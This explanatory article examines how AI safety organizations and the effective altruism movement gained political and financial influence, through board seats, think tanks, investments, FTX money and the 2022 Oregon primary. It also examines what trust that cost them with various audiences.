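# Legitimacy costs when AI safety organizations seek political and financial power

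## Legitimacy, influence and the organizations concerned

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, funders and companies that say one of their main purposes is to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence. These risks include criminals using AI to build weapons and people losing control of advanced systems. Since the mid-2010s, these organizations have sought influence over governments and AI companies through large donors, paid advisers, board seats, elite networks and, most recently, campaign money.

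AI safety organizations that seek political and financial power argue that published warnings may not be enough, and that somebody who takes the danger seriously needs to be present when decisions are made. But an organization that says it must gain power to prevent a disaster is asking other people to trust it with that power, and how it gains the power may undermine that trust. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "structural power-seeking" for a tendency to take actions that greatly increase one's power, whatever the motive.

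A legitimacy cost is trust or standing that an organization loses because of how it sought influence, compared with what would have happened otherwise. This comparison is difficult because anyone who wants to restrict a profitable technology will make enemies, however modestly they behave, and that opposition is not a legitimacy cost.

### The movement, the funder and the two companies

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it was an early source of money and staff for AI safety. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. A 2024 survey of the movement found an average age of about 32, with 70%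 of members leaning left and roughly the same share male. Malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare were early causes, and AI became prominent later. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health and development still receives much more money. EA has no leader who could decide that the movement should seek power, but its funders, charities and adherents can each seek it, and outsiders tend to hold all of them responsible for what one of them does.

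Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was for years the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. It reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money and left the nonprofit's board in control of it, so directors with no duty to maximize profit could dismiss the chief executive. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured the business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit kept a stake and the power to appoint directors.

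Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company is a public benefit corporation that develops the Claude models and presents safety as its reason for building powerful AI. Scribner cites *Time* reporting that found deep ties to effective altruism (EA) among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and adds that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, is a leading EA proponent, though, and works at Anthropic.

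### What legitimacy is, and what it is not

The sociologist Mark Suchman gave the most widely used definition of legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). He describes it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an organization does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs that some group of people shares. Because legitimacy depends on what an audience believes, an organization cannot grant it to itself, and two audiences with different norms can judge the same conduct in opposite ways. When the subject is influence, the relevant belief is the narrower one that an organization has a proper claim to the influence it holds.

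Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A congressional office where nobody understands machine learning may welcome an adviser paid by an AI safety funder for as long as the adviser is useful. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of the conduct itself. OpenAI could draw on it when it put a nonprofit board above its company, because people could think that arrangement was right without gaining anything from it.

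An organization has cognitive legitimacy when people understand it and take it for granted. *Moral multiplexity*, by Reinecke and Bommel, describes this in terms of the mostly unconscious assumptions people use to sort an organization into a class they already know. A cancer charity fits such a class, but a movement that pays for malaria nets, campaigns for chickens and funds research on rogue AI does not. Robinson concedes the point: "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes." A single arrangement can also have one of the three kinds of legitimacy and lack another. For example, the office that values its free adviser may be content with the arrangement, while voters who learn who pays the adviser's salary are not.

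In *Organizational Legitimacy*, a later review of the field, Deephouse, Bundy, Suchman and colleagues (2016) favour dropping "desirable" from the definition of legitimacy because it invites confusion with reputation, which is closer to being liked. They also sort organizations into four states: accepted (nobody is asking whether they are legitimate), proper (somebody asked and was satisfied), debated, and illegitimate. Debate often starts when an organization moves into a new domain, which describes fairly well what happens when a research charity takes up lobbying.

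Popularity is different from legitimacy. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2026) responds to the Trump administration's attacks on EA. He says that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it, while the president's own approval is deeply negative. If Singer is right, people like an idea about giving, but they can still object to its adherents holding seats on the board of an AI company.

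Credibility is the belief that what an organization says is honest and competent. A senator may believe a laboratory's warning about its own models and still think the laboratory should not draft the law. A similar gap between a warning and its source appeared in September 2026, while the administration was attacking EA by name. Nolan and Forlini report that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since that campaign began, and they cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll shows that the warning could spread while officials were denouncing some of the people who had given it, but it did not measure whom those Americans trusted.

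An organization has influence when it affects what other people decide. Money and position can give it influence even when it has little legitimacy, but that influence is harder to keep. Deephouse and colleagues find that legitimate organizations have wide freedom to act as they choose, while organizations whose legitimacy is debated have less freedom and are closely monitored.

### Whose trust is at stake

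At least six audiences matter here, and they know very different amounts.

Few US adults know what effective altruism (EA) is, and people who have never heard of an organization have no trust in it to lose. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to EA, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Some 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. When respondents had to explain what effective altruism meant, the estimate fell to 1–2%. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023), an earlier analysis, estimated awareness at 3%, or about 1% on a stricter test, and found no dramatic rise after the movement's worst scandal.

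Legislators and officials matter far more, though there are far fewer of them. Legislators have to think about voters and donors, so an adviser or a draft bill becomes a liability to them if its backers become one. Officials answer to whoever is in government, so their public statements are a poor guide to their private opinions, and their attitude to an organization can reverse after an election even if the organization has done nothing new.

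The people who build AI decide where to work and whether to back a colleague who raises an alarm. Other researchers, in machine learning and in fields such as AI ethics, can vouch for a safety organization's claims or dismiss them, and they compete with it for money and attention. Hardly anyone has measured what these two groups think. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) collected the available surveys. One reader asked about Bay Area technologists, machine-learning researchers and academics, guessing that people who knew of EA without belonging to it might think much worse of it than members or the public did. The reply was that no such study seemed to be planned. Evidence about people in policy is also weak. The same compilation includes a rumour that they had been "unusually spooked" by the scandal, and there is little firmer evidence than that.

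The last audience is the movement's own members, who supply the staff, many of the donations and much of the goodwill. They are the best-surveyed audience. Because they follow the movement's disputes closely, a scandal can affect them most.

Trust can also spread from one audience to another, because regulators, journalists and professional bodies watch each other's judgments. But what reassures one group may irritate another. Deephouse and colleagues describe research by Lamin and Zaheer, who found that Wall Street and the general public responded differently to the same kinds of defence from companies accused of using sweatshops.

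### Four ways the search for influence can cost trust

In *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* (1990), Blake Ashforth and Barrie Gibbs argued that organizations that visibly try to appear legitimate risk "protesting too much" and looking manipulative, and that their efforts to repair the damage can make it worse. AI safety organizations can lose legitimacy in four more specific ways.

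A **conflict of interest** can harm an organization even if nobody proves that money or loyalty biased its judgement. It is enough that an audience can see how it might have. Connor Williams (2026), who is sympathetic to restraint on AI, argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies and that others should take the lead. Such a conflict damages moral legitimacy first and credibility soon after, as listeners begin to discount each statement because of the speaker's stake. Disclosure helps only somewhat, because a funder whose wealth rises with the value of an AI company still has that interest after disclosing it.

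**Concealment** can do damage even when the arrangement itself is harmless. Suppose a legislator learns from a reporter, a year later, that an outside donor was paying for a trusted adviser. Even if the adviser's work was excellent, the legislator becomes less confident that there is nothing else to find, and this damage arrives late and all at once. People can honestly disagree about what counts as hidden. If a funder lists a grant on its website but nobody mentions it in the meeting, the grant will look open to the funder and may look covert to everyone else.

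An organization can also lose trust through **association with a disgraced ally**. People who know little about an organization judge it by their feelings about its affiliates, an effect that Haack and co-authors call "legitimacy spillover". EA's main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was the movement's most famous donor until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. In the 2025 survey by Rethink Priorities, respondents who clearly understood what EA was gave it an average rating of 4.4 if they also knew of FTX and 5.6 if they did not. The gap is consistent with spillover but doesn't prove it, because people who follow financial scandals may differ in other ways. New decisions can also revive old associations. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports "considerable uproar"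 when Manifund, an EA fundraising body, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and had also been convicted of fraud.

The remaining route is **counter-mobilization**, in which opponents organize because a group's influence is rising. It requires no misconduct, and a group with little influence would probably not provoke it. In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the presidential adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organizations pushing for tougher regulation. It is hard to say how much of this is a legitimacy cost. As Scribner explains, the administration's stated objection is that the AI safety worldview would let China pull ahead, and that objection would remain even if every safety organization had relied on small donations and disclosed all its meetings. The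 legitimacy cost is only the opposition added by how the organizations sought influence, for example by giving opponents a network they could portray as a conspiracy, or allies who would otherwise have stayed out.

### What would count as evidence of a cost

The cleanest evidence comes from surveys that ask the same audience the same question before and after an event, but few exist. General-population surveys on the legitimacy of particular organizations are rare in any field, according to Deephouse and colleagues. Surveys of EA often lack a good before-and-after comparison. Rethink Priorities' *FTX community response survey results* relied on members recalling, in the middle of the scandal, how satisfied they had been before the collapse, which is a weak baseline. The answers are nonetheless informative. Majorities still trusted EA organizations, while over 30% said they had substantially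 lost trust in EA's public figures or leadership. About a year later, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* found that trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further, which suggests that the loss of trust was more than a brief reaction.

Public approval of a movement may fall for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Between 2024 and 2025, Rethink Priorities detected a small drop in warmth towards EA among Americans who had never heard of it and had just read a short description. The drop was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less formal education. These respondents could hardly have been reacting to how the movement sought influence. Something else had changed, possibly attitudes to charity or to AI, which the description mentioned.

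The other good source of evidence is behaviour, such as officials no longer taking calls, allies leaving or bills failing. Studies of Toronto nonprofits found that endorsements and ties to other organizations raised their chances of survival, so legitimacy ought to affect how people treat an organization. But each of these signs can have other explanations. A bill can fail because its opponents had more votes, and an office can stop taking calls because someone new is in charge. Such events become strong evidence when the person who acted differently gave the reason, ideally at the time and even though doing so hurt them in some way. Donors' behaviour in 2023 is a useful example. After FTX fell, fundraisers reported that a couple of significant donors had grown more cautious about funding EA movement-building, that a few others had stepped up to fill the gap, and that most had barely changed.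 By far the largest effect was that FTX's own foundation had stopped giving, but only the donors' greater caution counts as a legitimacy cost.

Hostile articles are weaker evidence of lost legitimacy than their volume suggests. Pfeffer and Salancik's classic work on organizations offers a reason to count them, since it held that legitimacy is easiest to notice when it is absent, because "comments and attacks will occur". But writers also attack organizations they already disliked. The *New York Post* called EA a "wacky cult", and the conservative *Daily Caller* called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". From the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) presented it as justifying Silicon Valley's hoarding of wealth. None of these shows a reader changing their mind. Even well-founded outrage can leave an organization's position intact. *Organizational legitimacy and legitimizing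 myths* (Boersma) notes that Volkswagen's sales and share price rebounded after its scandal, and that 2.6 billion people remained active on Facebook after Facebook's own scandal.

An article matters if it discloses a fact that an audience acts on, or if officials use its language to shut someone out. Robinson responded to the bad press of 2026 by saying "We're on an up right now", and cited attendance at an October conference in New York as proof. He has an interest in believing this, and conference-goers are the friendliest audience available, but turnout is at least evidence of behaviour. There is no similar count of engineers who never applied for a job or legislators' aides who left an organization off an invitation list, so the costs that are easiest to document may not be the largest.

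## How AI safety groups built influence before 2022

In the early 2010s, few people had thought hard about the risks of advanced AI, and most academics who came across the idea dismissed it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that academics thought it "very fringe" until quite recently. The article appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The people who took the risks seriously had almost no public following, and they mostly sought out researchers, donors and officials rather than the public.

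### Why the field chose elites

Embarrassment was one reason some effective altruists avoided discussing AI risk in public. It sounded like science fiction, and they feared it would put off people who might otherwise give to the poor. In 2011 an influential member of the movement advised that the careers project later called 80,000 Hours should talk about "lives saved" in public and discuss existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) with committed members. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported AI safety charities, wrote in 2015 that even people like him agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it" in public.

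The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt collected these remarks in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* and concluded that the movement's founders had planned from the start to mislead donors. The quotations don't quite prove that. Members posted them on open forums, where others disagreed, and a 2017 survey found that newcomers typically started with poverty and took up other causes later. But the public material did differ from what insiders believed, and this bothered some members. Jan Kulveit, who ran a summer programme on rationality, wrote in 2018 that the arrangement felt, with some exaggeration, like "a conspiracy or a church". A year later an EA guide advised members to mention a wide range of causes so that nobody would feel tricked.

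The early organizers also believed that a few people would have far more impact than the rest. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its recruitment as a funnel, and said that bringing a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone along one stage. 80,000 Hours, which in 2016 named AI the world's most pressing problem, advised people individually on where to work. If a handful of laboratories and government offices would make the important decisions, a graduate who joined one of them might do more good than thousands of sympathetic voters.

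Publicity also looked dangerous. In explaining its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that institutions might one day need to keep some major breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. Two years later, in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it worried that drawing attention to AI and security could bring regulation too early and do harm, and that governments would chase technological superiority and make an arms race more likely. Explaining the risk without making AI sound like a weapon worth having would be much easier for an adviser in a private meeting than in a public campaign.

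These fears were reasonable for a small field, but they left it with few outside allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) faults a technical community for sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action. Such a coalition probably wasn't available in 2015, when almost nobody had used a capable chatbot.

### Puerto Rico, OpenAI and Georgetown

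In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico, with no reporters present. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, which *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes as the donation that started the institute. That July the institute awarded about $7 million, most of it Musk's, to 37 research teams. Established computer scientists could now work on safety without joining a movement, and there is little sign that the grants reduced trust in the field.

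In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and comparatively little from the money.

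Open Philanthropy reasoned that a small number of organizations at the front of AI research would probably be essential. They could give safety researchers a place to work, raise the "profile and legitimacy" of safety research, and shape policy if powerful AI arrived soon. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Expecting the size of its grant to OpenAI to surprise people, it explained that it would pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

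Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties rules out a charge of concealment, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates "based in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI.

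Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the laboratory must be getting something else, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant exceeded all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy had hoped that OpenAI would lend legitimacy to safety work, and Hoffman thought Open Philanthropy was also lending legitimacy to OpenAI. Both could be true, and if so, the funder had tied its own standing to the future conduct of a company where it had one board vote.

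In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant defended the arrangement, arguing that young companies normally give board seats to major early backers and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been inviting a partner to join, with no pressure to accept, rather than selling a seat to close a deal. Another contributor conceded that it is hard to show what any one director changed. Open Philanthropy had promised to ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, and the public evidence doesn't settle that question. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined it the same year and was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023.

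By then Toner was working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Open Philanthropy had recommended $55 million over five years in January 2019 for Georgetown University to launch CSET, which would advise the government on AI and national security and train people for policy jobs. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, led it, and his founding team included veterans of the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Open Philanthropy had asked leaders in defence and intelligence about Matheny, and reported that they respected him. It was funding advisers whom officials already trusted, and who could get a hearing much more easily than strangers warning about rogue AI.

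Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that it might be too early to give useful advice, and that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the Biden White House in 2021. Open Philanthropy had added $8 million that January, and in August it recommended another $38.92 million, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million and named its main funder. It had grown to more than 50 full-time staff.

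### Anthropic and the alliance with the companies

Until 2021, the field's funders had mostly made donations. When the Amodeis and their colleagues founded Anthropic that year, some of those donors became investors, so people who had funded warnings about AI could now also profit from its sale. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, led a first round of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. A second round in 2022 raised $580 million, with Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX as the lead investor. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that most of the money in the second round came from effective altruists and from rationalists, a related community that grew up around the forum LessWrong.

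In the same 2022 post, Alexander set out the case for working with AI companies. He began with how odd it looked, comparing AI safety to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil executives and Greenpeace went to the same parties. Safety advocates, he wrote, had helped found the three leading laboratories, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Alexander's main argument for keeping the alliance was that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to the companies that could be shamed. If those companies slowed down, the lead in the AI race would pass to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety, or eventually to China. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. Under the alliance, companies also paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards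 safety, but open conflict might make them as hostile to its advocates as Texas oilmen are to environmentalists.

Alexander acknowledged the weak points. He admitted that the dates were invented, and that if the real gap were 30 years, the extra time might be worth having even with a less careful company in front. OpenAI's creation had probably started a race against DeepMind, so safety advocates had helped cause part of what they feared. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, some thought somebody else was working on it. He also described a possible bargain in which regulation would let only three big companies research advanced AI, slowly and carefully. He disliked the idea but would accept it if nothing else worked. He called a milder version, in which companies helped draft the rules, "company-approved regulatory capture". He was partly joking, but critics who suspected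 that safety rules would protect incumbents could quote the phrase as evidence.

The race argument is strongest if friendly companies stay friendly once large profits are at stake. An ally who depends on a company for models, salaries and goodwill has little leverage if the company changes. Close ties also created at least the appearance of conflicts of interest. Transformer found that funders, safety researchers and company staff often live, work and date within the same small circle, though its sources said that people generally handled these ties in good faith.

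### Cremer and Kemp's charge of elitism

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized the field from inside it, while working at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that studied existential risk. They argued that its dominant school, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", rested on three uncommon beliefs: transhumanism, which values the move to enhanced or digital beings; total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, which gives priority, at least in some decisions, to effects on the very distant future.

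Cremer and Kemp argued that few people hold these beliefs and that they were built into definitions that sounded neutral, though they did not claim the beliefs were false. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, had defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under that definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Most people would probably be surprised to learn that a body advising their government held this view.

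They borrowed the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that random selection would be unlikely to produce. They wrote that the field was "decidedly elitist" by this definition. They also considered it elitist in the ordinary sense, because it depended on billionaires and clustered around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. They counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for AI risks by December 2021. In reply to the objection that these were only scholars, they cited a report by the UN Secretary-General that had taken up the idea of existential risk and a London think tank that was passing the scholars' advice to the British government.

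Cremer and Kemp also thought the field's narrow membership affected its advice. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century, yet it recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than a moratorium or citizens' surveys. People who did not long for a high-technology future might have made different recommendations. Cremer and Kemp wanted a more diverse field and democratic deliberation over which risks to run.

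In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) wrote that she and Kemp had taken their paper through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the process. She said that some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared that the paper would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified, but that a field working under it was "neither free nor fair".

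The replies came quickly and were mostly kind. William MacAskill apologized and offered to find funding for more criticism of the movement's ideas. Another grantmaker promised not to hold such papers against anyone when making funding decisions, and a commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the organization would be displeased did not speak for it. Others criticized the paper itself. One reader called it poorly argued and said it tried to cover too much and ignored the standard answers to its objections. The same reader asked what people had actually done when they "tried to prevent" publication.

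Cremer named nobody and described no grant that a funder had refused, so her account is good evidence that researchers were afraid but no evidence that funders retaliated. The funders' assurances don't fully resolve the concern. When one donor supports most of a field, junior researchers can censor themselves without being asked to, and several members privately thanked the authors for saying what they would not dare to write. This loss of trust was among the field's own researchers and came before the FTX scandal.

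### Ahmed and colleagues on a closed community

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed noticed the same close-knit group at AI events. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she decided to study the group in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was about to extend its reach. She said some computer science professors took his foundation's grants to buy themselves out of teaching without looking into the ideas behind the money.

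In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their work as an ethnography, a close study of a group's practices.

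They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. Recruitment and research reinforced each other. A student might join a reading group, find the community's forums, take career advice there, and end up at an AI company, reading safety papers by others who had followed the same path. Members brought their ideas with them as they spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, and outside criticism did little to reduce their influence.

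A study of how a community works can't show that its claims are wrong. Researchers in most scientific fields use their own jargon, recruit students and trust people they know. The AI safety community was unusual in combining a few donors, a small membership and access to government. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* identifies the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation as a weakness, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check their claims.

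Ahmed's sharpest complaint was about disclosure. She told Hendrix that tobacco companies face disclosure rules when they fund research, but that she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest leaving out a project's connection to EA. The large grants are a partial exception, since Open Philanthropy publicly disclosed the OpenAI board seat and the shared house.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw the community's influence in a US Senate roadmap's section on AI risks but doubted how far it went. Safety researchers also had a practical defence of their closed habits. Conference review takes at least three months, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, compared that wait in Transformer to three years elsewhere. Hiring someone familiar saves the work of vetting a stranger. But when Krueger asked safety researchers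 outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

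## The FTX fortune and its collapse, 2021 to 2024

Sam Bankman-Fried, the field's biggest new donor of 2022, came from its own small circle. He met William MacAskill in 2013, while he was an undergraduate at MIT. MacAskill persuaded him to take a high-paying job in finance and give the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give", according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. Bankman-Fried went to the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and in the autumn of 2017 he started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits. Two EA donors supplied much of the early capital. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first funding round, lent Alameda $110 million in cryptocurrency.

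Bankman-Fried founded the exchange FTX in 2019 while still running Alameda. Within three years he was a billionaire with a foundation, a super PAC and a large share of an AI company.

### Where the money went

The FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund in late February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, the fund promised at least $100 million in its first year and said $1 billion was possible. The philosopher Nick Beckstead ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it without pay. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in the first four months.

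| Cause | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
| "Empowering exceptional people" | 18 | $10 million |
| Institutions for better knowledge and forecasting | 21 | $8 million |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7 million |
| Everything else | 47 | about $23 million |

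AI projects received the most awards, but they were fairly small, averaging about $260,000. The largest was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model. Others paid for a summer course in machine-learning safety for up to 100 students, a Cornell mathematician's work on alignment, and a researcher and an assistant in Washington working on AI policy and skilled immigration. AI Impacts received up to $250,000 to repeat its survey of when AI experts expected machines to outperform people.

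The fund's favourite method was "regranting", in which it gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away. It checked their choices for risks and conflicts of interest, and approved most of them within 72 hours. It approved one grant within a day so that a law student could turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity. Regranting turned up projects the staff had never heard of, but the fund had looked for regrantors among "people who share our values", so the money reached new recipients largely through people the movement already trusted.

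The Future Fund's staff chose the recipients of more than half of the money, making 25 awards worth $73 million. These included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, where MacAskill sat on the advisory board. TIME later counted more than $33 million in grants from the fund to organizations connected to him, about a fifth of everything the fund gave.

Bankman-Fried's largest payment to an AI organization was an investment in Anthropic. He invested $500 million, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024), for a stake that Unchained put at about 8%. The investment was 25 times what the Future Fund had given to AI projects by June.

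He also spent heavily on politics, mostly in the name of preventing pandemics. His brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group founded in 2020. The group could keep its donors secret but openly named Sam as a major funder. A super PAC called Protect Our Future appeared in January 2022 and promised to support candidates who took pandemics seriously. Its president, Michael Sadowsky, also listed Guarding Against Pandemics as his employer.

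### The Oregon primary

Carrick Flynn, 35, was one of nine candidates in the May 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th Congressional District. He had never held office. VanderHart (2022), in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?*, reports that Flynn grew up poor in a small Oregon town, lost his home in a flood, attended college on a scholarship, and went on to Yale Law School. He then spent years studying AI risk at the Centre for the Governance of AI and worked as a researcher at Georgetown. He had also helped write a pandemic-prevention plan that Congress left out of its 2021 infrastructure bill, and he said reviving it was a key reason for running.

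Flynn said he had never spoken to Bankman-Fried, and the law barred the super PAC from coordinating with his campaign. But the two men had acquaintances in common. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Flynn's former boss at Oxford, now awarded biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy. In a forum post, *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention*, he urged effective altruists to give Flynn the legal maximum if they thought a win would do more good than $50 million in donations. VanderHart observed that the post contained little about Oregon. Flynn's own campaign reported raising $830,000, the vast majority of it from other states.

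The super PAC spent far more. Its spending had passed $7 million by late April and reached $8.6 million in early May, the largest independent expenditure in any US House primary, according to Willamette Week's *The 6th District Food Chain* (2022). The final total was more than $11 million. Axios' *Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary* (2022) had reported in April that the PAC pledged only $10 million for all its 2022 races.

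That month the House Majority PAC, which was close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi and rarely took sides between Democrats, added about $1 million for Flynn. East Oregonian's *Democratic rivals say Oregon’s new congressional district is not for sale* reported that six of his rivals jointly condemned the decision. The political committee of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus protested on behalf of Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Loretta Smith, a Black former county commissioner, accused party leaders of taking Black women for granted, and Senator Jeff Merkley called the intervention "flat-out wrong". One campaign manager speculated that Bankman-Fried had promised the party money in return, but VanderHart found no such payment in the filings.

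Local reporters made the same point. Willamette Week's *How Oregon’s New Congressional District Could Become a Colony* (2022) warned of rule by a "distant crypto prince" and noted that Bankman-Fried was paying for two commercials on Portland television, one for FTX and one for Flynn. The newspaper also reported that Flynn had voted only twice since he was 18.

Salinas led Flynn 41% to 19% in the early returns, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022), and about 38% to 19% in a fuller count. Spending for Flynn came to about $14 million, or $1,217 for each vote he received, compared with about $101 a vote by Salinas's side.

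Other things besides the money hurt Flynn. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) reported that he never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and that he angered environmentalists by criticizing protections for the spotted owl. Salinas was also running an advertisement about abortion rights when the Supreme Court's draft decision overturning *Roe v. Wade* leaked. Flynn had no support comparable to hers. On election night, *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (Stites and Brynelson, 2022) listed her backing from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a large union and the state's main conservation voters' league.

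Daniel Eth, an effective altruist, drew fairly optimistic conclusions in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*. Carrick Flynn had come second of nine despite weak local ties, and Eth guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a one-in-five chance of reaching Congress if they prepared properly. He thought Flynn's crypto connection had been a real liability, unlike his EA connection. Flynn was a vegan who had written about superintelligent AI with Nick Bostrom, but his opponents had not used either fact against him. Bankman-Fried had also put between $1 million and $2 million behind each of several more experienced candidates, whose rivals had attacked them over the crypto connection too, mostly without success.

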